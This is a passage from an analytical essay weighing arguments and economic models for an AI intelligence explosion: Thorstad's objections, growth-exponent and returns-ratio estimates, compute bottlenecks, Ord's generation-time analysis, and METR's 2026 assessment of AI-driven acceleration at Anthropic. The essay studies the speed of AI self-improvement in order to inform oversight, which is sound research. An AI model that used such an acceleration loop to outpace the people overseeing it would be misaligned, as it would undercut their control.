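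Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law. Chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that each doubling took 18 times as much research at the end of the period as at the beginning. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would have the same trouble, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

The best reply is that all of this evidence that ideas get harder to find is compatible with an explosion, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took roughly 15 percent more research than the one before. Suppose that AI did the research, and that each doubling of the chips doubled the amount of research it could do. Each doubling would then take little more than half as long as the last, because the supply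 of research would double while the difficulty rose by only 15 percent. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out the general condition for an explosion.

The calculation favours believers because it ignores the time needed to build chip factories and assumes that doubling computing power doubles useful research. A critic commenting on *rebooting the singularity* disputed the second assumption, arguing that AI systems running in parallel are identical clones, while human researchers have different training and ideas. One of the paper's authors asked him to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. Her copies could retrain and specialise, the author argued, while a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to accept less and less able ones. The critic agreed that a few Avas would help almost in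 proportion to their number, but thought a company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots. Neither had data on how much thousands of copies would add.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's third objection is that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of the work in a program becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the program runs only ten times faster. Mining materials, building factories and generating electricity might hold up AI research in the same way.

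The arithmetic is correct, but it limits the speed of progress, not how far progress can go. In ten years, a laboratory working ten times faster would do research that would have taken a century at the old pace. In his summary, Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck could "halt" an intelligence explosion, but this example shows only that research would stop getting faster. The limit also rises if AI takes over part of the slow step. With 99 percent of the work automated, research could go up to a hundred times faster. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, but the model can't show whether that would happen in real laboratories.

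Thorstad's fourth objection concerns physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely produces too much heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He expects any other way of improving AI to run into limits too.

Nobody in this debate denies that such limits exist, but they count against claim 4 only if they take effect before AI is far beyond humans. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human brains are near the limits of possible intelligence, since it would be surprising if evolution had stopped there. The end of Moore's law also matters less than it might seem. On Astral Codex Ten's figures, AI's effective computing power has been growing about 10.7-fold a year, while Moore's law, at a doubling every two years, gives only about 1.4-fold. Most of the growth must have come from better algorithms and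 from buying more chips. Thorstad's point about money applies to buying chips, because spending can't keep multiplying forever.

Chalmers's conclusion covers only what happens if there are no defeaters, and he counts a shortage of resources as a possible defeater. A shortage that stopped the process therefore wouldn't refute his argument. This makes the argument easier to defend, but anyone who wants to know what will happen has to estimate the chance of a defeater separately.

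### Does more computing power bring more intelligence?

Thorstad's last objection is that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest improvements in what computers can do. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

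This is a serious objection to anyone who treats computing power as a measure of intelligence, but whether progress follows a straight line depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in its rating but exponentially in its odds. Chalmers admitted that his argument also depends on the scale, since if it works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

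The useful scale for the feedback loop is how much AI research a system can do. Chess ratings and transistor counts don't measure that. Thorstad can reasonably ask proponents for a better measure, and in 2024 they had little to offer.

### Do Chalmers and Bostrom answer these doubts?

Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing helped to create the computer and the average person creates nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when plenty of easy discoveries were left, so it can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right.

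Chalmers has a better argument, which doesn't need the thesis. In his second paper called *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on the first, he imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Even if nothing could be much cleverer than the best humans, large numbers of very fast AI researchers might still come close to AI++. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks apply to this argument too, since fast thinkers still have to wait for experiments.

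Thorstad thinks three of Bostrom's five reasons describe plausible improvements that needn't lead to an explosion. For example, humanity already has the Library of Congress, and its benefits have been limited. He thinks the other two, the single insight and the turn to self-improvement, restate the hypothesis without evidence. Bostrom also supported his claim that improving AI would get easier by supposing that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Bloom's figures show that the effort spent on improving chips rose enormously, which counts against Bostrom on this point.

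All this shows that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't proved their case. Thorstad goes further and writes near the start of his paper that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". His objections support the weaker conclusion, which he also draws, that nobody should yet be very confident in the hypothesis.

### What has changed since 2024

Some of the replies are stronger now than when a journal accepted Thorstad's paper in March 2024. The reply about the supply of research was almost entirely hypothetical then, because AI did little AI research, but the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic now gives it some support. Bostrom had suggested that AI might use its general reasoning to improve itself, which Thorstad dismissed as a bare hope. There is now some evidence that this has begun, though none that it will last.

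Newer sceptical claims have also dated. El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that people had come up with every major advance in AI design, and that experiments in self-improvement levelled off after a cycle or two. The point about self-improvement still fits what Zhang and colleagues found. The point about human advances is now weaker evidence about what AI will do next, because Claude made a crucial suggestion in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026.

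El Louadi also inferred diminishing returns from the drop in yearly gains on the MMLU test, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

The data on drugs and crops and the arithmetic of bottlenecks have not changed. The proportionality thesis is about many generations of AI, each designed mostly by the one before, and nobody has observed such a series yet.

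### Logic, definition and measurement

People can settle some steps in these arguments by thinking, while others need data.

| Step | Kind of question | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Enough equal proportional gains lead to AI far beyond humans | Logic | True |
| A process can't run faster than its slowest part allows | Logic | True, but the size of that part is a matter of measurement |
| Improvement equals effort divided by difficulty | Definition | True because of how Bostrom defines difficulty |
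| How far beyond humans counts as AI++, and on what scale | Definition | People choose, and the choice affects whether the argument works |
| Ideas get harder to find | Measurement | Well supported for research by people |
| More computing power gives proportionately more research | Measurement | Disputed |
| Each generation of AI can improve the next by at least as much | Measurement | Unknown beyond the first steps |

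The logical form of Good's argument isn't enough to establish its conclusion, as a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed. Suppose people train a superteacher, better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would believe its conclusion. Chalmers answers that better teachers may not produce proportionately better pupils, and that human brains limit what anyone can learn. AI design may be different, but only evidence about AI design can show that.

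### What can a layperson learn from the exchange?

One of Goldman's tests is how well each side answers the other. Some of the opponents here have read each other closely, which is a good sign. Thorstad thanks Davidson for comments on an early draft, and Davidson later helped write a reply. Thorstad also admits that his opponents have built models that contradict his conclusion.

When people on both sides accept a point, a layperson can be fairly confident of it and concentrate on what remains in dispute. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends the hypothesis against the AI researcher Toby Walsh, but accepts that after the first easy improvements "the law of diminishing returns quickly sets in". They still disagree about whether AI would be far beyond humans by the time returns diminish.

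Counting replies is much less useful. Chalmers received 26 commentaries, and seven rejected the singularity outright, but he complained that none focused on the proportionality thesis. One of the seven, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions required each gain to be at least a fixed size. A layperson would be right to accept this reply as a matter of logic, but someone still has to show that real systems would keep making gains of that size.

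A lack of good replies to an argument is also hard to interpret. François Chollet, who created the programming tool Keras, published an essay against the intelligence explosion and then complained that he had received only bad arguments and insults in return. He asked whether this confirmed that he was right or just showed what kind of people argue online. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes his question and then answers the essay in detail. Someone who judged the debate a few days earlier would not have seen that answer.

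Academics and forum writers also have different standards. Thorstad says he answered Chalmers and Bostrom because they are excellent philosophers who had made the case at length, and that forum and blog posts didn't meet the standard he wanted to respond to. That is reasonable for a philosopher with limited time, but many of the newer arguments first appeared in such posts. Laypeople may therefore think believers have no answer to Thorstad if they read only journals, or that believers answered him long ago if they read only forums.

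## What would have to be true for AI progress to feed on itself?

AI progress can feed on itself if each improvement in AI adds more to AI research than the next improvement requires. Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find is about how much research the next improvement requires, and his opponents' reply is about how much AI adds. Economists compare the two in a short equation, and several have recently tried to estimate its values. Most of their central estimates are close to the borderline between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down.

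### A model of the loop

Let *A* stand for how good AI is. The basic equation is:

speed of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

The sign ^ means "to the power of", and *k* is a constant that sets the starting pace. The growth exponent, *r*, measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. Doubling *A* doubles the speed of improvement if *r* is 1, multiplies it by about 2.3 if *r* is 1.2, and multiplies it by about 1.74 if *r* is 0.8.

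Suppose *A* first doubles in 12 months. The next doubling is twice as large a gain, from 2 to 4 instead of from 1 to 2. With *r* = 1, the speed has also doubled, so the second doubling takes 12 months too. With *r* = 1.2, the speed is 2.3 times as high, so the second doubling takes 2 ÷ 2.3, or 0.87, times as long as the first. With *r* = 0.8, the speed is 1.74 times as high, so it takes 2 ÷ 1.74, or 1.15, times as long. Each later doubling differs from the one before it by the same ratio.

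| Growth exponent | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 42 months | 242 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 70 months |

Ten doublings make *A* about a thousand times as large. With an exponent of 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 93 months, at which point *A* would be infinite. Hardly anyone expects this to happen, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

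The threshold in Yudkowsky's chain reaction corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1. Ajeya Cotra calls the outcomes above and below it "foom" and "fizzle", according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. "Fizzle" may be too strong a word, because with an exponent of 0.8, progress keeps slowing but has no upper limit. The engineer in the earlier example expects each gain to be half the size of the last, and so thinks total progress will never pass a fixed limit. To defend that view, the engineer needs evidence of such a limit as well as evidence that ideas get harder to find.

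The starting pace matters as much as the exponent. If the first doubling took one month instead of 12, ten doublings with an exponent of 0.8 would take only 20 months. AI could then get far ahead of humans even though each doubling took longer than the last.

### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that many of the newer models build on:

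speed of improvement = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive it is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. The gain is usually smaller because some researchers try the same things or get in each other's way. With λ = 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only about 52 percent faster.

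β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as AI improves. If β were 0, the same group of researchers would improve AI by the same percentage every year, however good it already was. With β = 0.4, their yearly percentage improvement falls by about 24 percent each time *A* doubles.

Now suppose that AI does the research. Let *A* be its efficiency, meaning how much research labour it supplies for each unit of computing power, and let *C* be the amount of computing power. Then *L* = *C* × *A*, because doubling the efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

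speed of improvement = δ × (*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(1 − β) = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If the computing power stays fixed, everything before the last *A* is a constant, which is the *k* of the basic equation. The growth exponent is therefore:

*r* = 1 + λ − β

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which makes progress 52 percent faster, while harder ideas make it 24 percent slower. Together, these raise the growth rate by about 15 percent, so the next doubling takes 13 percent less time. If β were 0.8 instead, harder ideas would outweigh the extra researchers, and the exponent would be 0.8.

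If ideas get harder to find, a fixed number of human researchers can never raise the exponent above the threshold, because without the feedback from *A* to *L* it is only 1 − β. Laboratories have kept up their pace partly by hiring more people. AI that does research adds λ to the exponent, so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β.

Some papers instead use *r* for the ratio λ/β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it this way, as does the later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Like the growth exponent, this "returns ratio" is above 1 exactly when progress speeds up, but the two numbers usually differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the growth exponent is 1.2 and the returns ratio is 1.5.

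### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from past growth rates. For years, laboratories added staff while the efficiency of AI grew at a fairly steady rate. In Jones's model, this can happen only if the extra effort just offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and then λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe the ratio more simply as the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

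The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for every 1.24 doublings of staff, a ratio of 1.07. The table compares this with other published estimates that Tadepalli collected.

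| What the researchers studied | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one range is entirely above 1. The estimates also aren't independent. Two of them start from data on computer vision, and Davidson commented on Tadepalli's paper.

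Davidson and Houlden's estimate shows how much judgement can go into such a number. They start with a ratio of 1.4, from data on how quickly computer vision systems became cheaper to train. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also lets a laboratory train a more capable model, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing in their scenario, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to design new algorithms for, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. The result is close to the starting ratio, but without the first doubling, the same percentage changes would give about 0.6.

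The underlying data are uncertain too. Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient, ranging from 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest alone would give a returns ratio of about 0.1, and the highest alone about 1.4.

### Two conditions instead of one

In the basic equation, enough poor researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks that all have to be done, and AI can do only some of them.

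An explosion then requires two kinds of progress. AI has to become capable of doing a larger share of the tasks, or the pace of research will be limited by the people who do the rest. It also has to become more efficient, so that laboratories can get more work out of the same computers as AI takes on more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own returns ratio, and both ratios must be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates the ratio for capability at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate is based on METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete half the time. Tadepalli estimates that each time this length doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. The calculation assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. If some short tasks need rare judgement, such as choosing which idea to pursue, people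 could still have to do them even when AI can complete very long programming tasks.

The ratio for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49 percent probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the chosen ranges and on whether the model is right. The simulations do show that growth in efficiency matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

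Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to find out whether the loop is already strong enough. They multiply three quantities:

returns ratio × rise in capability from better efficiency × rise in research effort from better capability

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. One estimate puts the returns ratio at about 1, because AI efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The same analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Given its estimate of how the index rises with efficiency, each additional point would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive to meet the condition.

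Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period when the company's best model gained 16 points, and sixteen increases of 9 percent multiply to about four. The researchers think the engineers very probably overstated the gain, so the true figure would be lower still. But 9 percent is an average, and the researchers think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19 percent. So the loop could have been too weak on average and still have crossed the threshold recently.

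### Does research run short of experiments?

Researchers can't know whether a new training method works until they test it, and testing takes computing power. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on whether research labour can substitute for computing power. Researchers who are more careful may learn as much from a few small experiments as others do from many large ones. The table uses the earlier example, with λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and a first doubling in 12 months, and holds computing power fixed.

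| How labour and computing power combine | Growth exponent | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Labour can take the place of experiments | 1.2 | 70 months |
| Both count equally, and each can partly make up for the other | 0.9 | 167 months |
| Every unit of labour needs a fixed amount of computing power | 0.6 | 563 months |

In the last case, extra AI researchers contribute nothing, so the exponent falls back to 1 − β. The same assumptions about duplicated effort and ideas getting harder to find can therefore lead to either an explosion or decades of slowing progress.

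Davidson and Houlden assume the middle case. Their returns ratio of 1.2 already allows for it and, with their typical values, corresponds to a growth exponent of only about 1.05. Each doubling would then take about 97 percent as long as the one before, so progress would accelerate much less than with an exponent of 1.2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether AI laboratories can substitute computing power for employees. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. If laboratories use much more computing power per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two are probably good substitutes. If the mix hardly changes, laboratories probably need them in fixed proportions.

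The elasticity of substitution measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other in research. If it is above 1, they can do so readily, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back research. Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when wages rose by 10 percent relative to the price of computing power, laboratories used about 28 percent more computing power per employee. On this estimate, a fixed supply of chips need not prevent an explosion.

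Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of the models themselves. Testing an idea on a model close to the best available takes far more computing power today than it did ten years ago, so they replaced the amount of computing power with the number of such experiments a laboratory could run. The elasticity came out at −0.10, which is impossible in their theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, additional researchers are almost useless without more experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

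The two results differ because the price of a unit of computing power fell sharply relative to wages, but models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The data for the first are better, but if it were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed the result. The second depends heavily on the assumption that research computing was a third of training computing at every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they based this ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing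 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. The two figures may count different things as training, but an assessor can't draw a firm conclusion from a study that depends on such an uncertain number.

Fixed computing power might also slow progress because many inventions help much more when the system is large. Researchers led by Hans Gundlach found this by rebuilding older AI systems with and without particular inventions. By their count, efficiency improved nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold improvement was independent of scale. Past gains might therefore be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve if they had to work with the same machines for years. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues point out that people may have invented methods for larger machines because they knew larger machines were coming. AI researchers with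 fixed machines would look for methods that suit those machines.

In reality, computing power won't stay fixed, because better AI earns money that laboratories can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a wider loop, like those Forethought describes.

### How long does each round take?

The basic equation also leaves out the delay before an improvement helps to produce the next one. A laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can do any research. The generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes, can be seconds for a change to the instructions and tools around a model, months for a better way of training one, and decades for a new kind of chipmaking machine.

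In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord works out what this means for growth to infinity. If no round can take less than a month, there are at most 12 rounds in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* is finite at every date, no matter how large the steps are. For *A* to reach infinity in a finite time, infinitely many rounds must fit into that time, so the rounds must shorten towards zero quickly enough that their total length is finite. The only other condition is that *A* keeps growing past every limit, which can happen even if each round adds less than the one before.

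Solomonoff's series of two years, one year, half a year and so on meets the first condition, since it adds up to four years. But the total can grow without limit even if the rounds shrink toward zero. If round *n* took 2/*n* years (2 years, 1 year, two thirds of a year, half a year and so on), the first million rounds would last about 29 years, and the total would have no limit.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose each round takes exactly one year, and the first doubles *A*, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. After five years, *A* would be 32,768 times its starting level and growing faster every year, but it would never reach infinity. Ord concludes that once models include the length of each round, strong feedback normally produces this kind of growth and leads to infinity only in a special case.

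A minimum time per round may matter little in practice. If no round in Solomonoff's series could take less than a month, the first five doublings would take 46.5 months, and *A* would then double every month. That is ordinary exponential growth, but it amounts to about 4,000-fold a year. Ord's result supports Thorstad's doubts about growth to infinity, but claim 4 requires only that the speed-up last until AI is far beyond humans.

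Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over the research, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential than at the start, and eventually it levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

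### How much progress before it ends?

Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how far AI would get before reaching such a ceiling. They start from AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that software progress would at first be between two and 32 times as fast as before, most likely about eight times. They also guess that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching the ceiling. They assume that the returns ratio falls steadily, reaching zero at the ceiling.

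With these assumptions, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it makes at least ten. Roughly three years passed between OpenAI's GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and the first version of ChatGPT. They think a jump of this size, starting from AI as good as top researchers, would produce AI well beyond humans in many fields.

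If the ratio starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings on the way to the ceiling. Progress would speed up until then and slow down afterwards. Much of the progress in their forecast therefore depends on the initial jump in speed, and their main evidence for that jump is researchers' guesses and simple calculations. Both percentages apply only after AI has fully automated AI research, so an assessor has to multiply them by the chance that this happens.

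### What to measure

The models can't give an assessor a reliable probability for claim 4, but they do show which measurements would help:

- **Efficiency:** how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls, both for training AI and for running it.
- **Research inputs:** how quickly laboratories increase their staff, their computing power for experiments and their use of AI researchers, and how much they spend on each.
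- **Feedback:** how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI improves by a given amount, and whether this effect is growing.
- **Substitution:** how much faster a laboratory would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers could at least ask managers.
- **Generation time:** how long each round takes, and how short it could become. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report this separately for the main stages of training.

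One year's figures won't be enough, because the exponent can change as AI improves. An explosion could stall even if the value is above 1 today, or start later if it is below 1. Rough measurements also can't distinguish 0.95 from 1.05, a difference that decides whether progress slows down or speeds up.

Another difficulty is that the derivation above uses a single number, *A*, which measures only efficiency. Growth in *A* therefore means more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and thinks it probably understates what could happen, because AI could also make its successors more intelligent. Tadepalli likewise leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than any human at choosing what to investigate.

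Progress in *A* can also make AI seem more capable than it is. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so Seth's complaint that AI is strong at code but weak at common sense could remain true even if *A* grew very fast. Even within AI research, AI may improve only some parts of the work, and the other parts would then hold back the rest, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks.

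A better AI system is not necessarily better at producing its successor. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of self-improving systems, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that a system can keep getting better at its tasks while the method that improves it stays the same. Anyone assessing whether the feedback loop is getting stronger should therefore look for improvement in the method too.

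Some measures could even reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If a system stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, this average would become infinite, but the system would only be 100 percent reliable on that task and might still be unable to learn a new one.

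## What do measurements of AI research show so far?

The best measurement so far comes from the evaluator METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI was probably the main cause. This finding supports claim 3, that AI speeds up progress in AI, but it adds little support for claim 4, because in its first year a speed-up that will soon fade looks much like one that will last.

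Companies and surveys report many other numbers, some more striking than METR's. An assessor can ask which claim each number bears on and how large its likelihood ratio is. Even a striking number has a ratio near 1 if it was about as likely to appear whether the claim is true or false.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models. METR also saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models, although it didn't ask to try those models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Those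 scores matter because a model can help with research inside a company for months before the public hears of it.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At the new rate, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years at the old rate. The estimate changes a good deal with the method.

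| Method | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices by METR | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers, not only Anthropic | 1.4 times |
| A one-off jump, then a new steady pace (dprkay) | 1.63 times after the jump |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case its later progress looks faster than it was and part of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do.

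The last row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), in which a reader of METR's assessment redrew METR's graph with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new class of model, and a steeper slope afterwards. This fitted the data quite well. The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters because a company can get a jump by building a bigger model, but it can't do that every few months. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a jump alone could explain the scores of the public models, but not those of the unreleased ones. dprkay agrees that METR has ruled out a jump alone, so both accept that the slope has changed but differ over how much.

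METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The AI Futures Project reached the same figure. But if the pace were 1.3 times the old one, the bottom of METR's range, and AI accounted for half of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.15 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

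Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80 percent. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is the most relevant to claim 4 in the assessment, but it is also one of the hardest for readers to verify.

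So a layperson mostly has to trust METR, and there are some reasons to. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it did so prominently. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

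Suppose METR would have had a 60 percent chance of reaching the conclusion in its assessment if AI were speeding up Anthropic's progress by half or more, and a 15 percent chance if the effect were small. The likelihood ratio would be 4, which would move someone from even odds to an 80 percent probability that the speedup is that large. On claim 4, the ratio is much closer to 1, because the engineer who expects the gains to fade also expects a large first round.

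METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, those with clear criteria for success, and METR is unsure how far it extends to messier work. Headlines tend to omit this limit. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had said in its August risk report. In the public version, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR thought the public report had understated the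 acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible for the Singularity hypothesis, but it matters to Anthropic because the company's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not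 what it had observed.

The August wording was true on Anthropic's own central estimate, but it gave only an upper limit, so a reader could not tell whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.99. Anyone who took the report as a sign of modest progress would have been wrong. Readers can learn little from an upper limit unless the company also gives its best guess.

### What Anthropic counts

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

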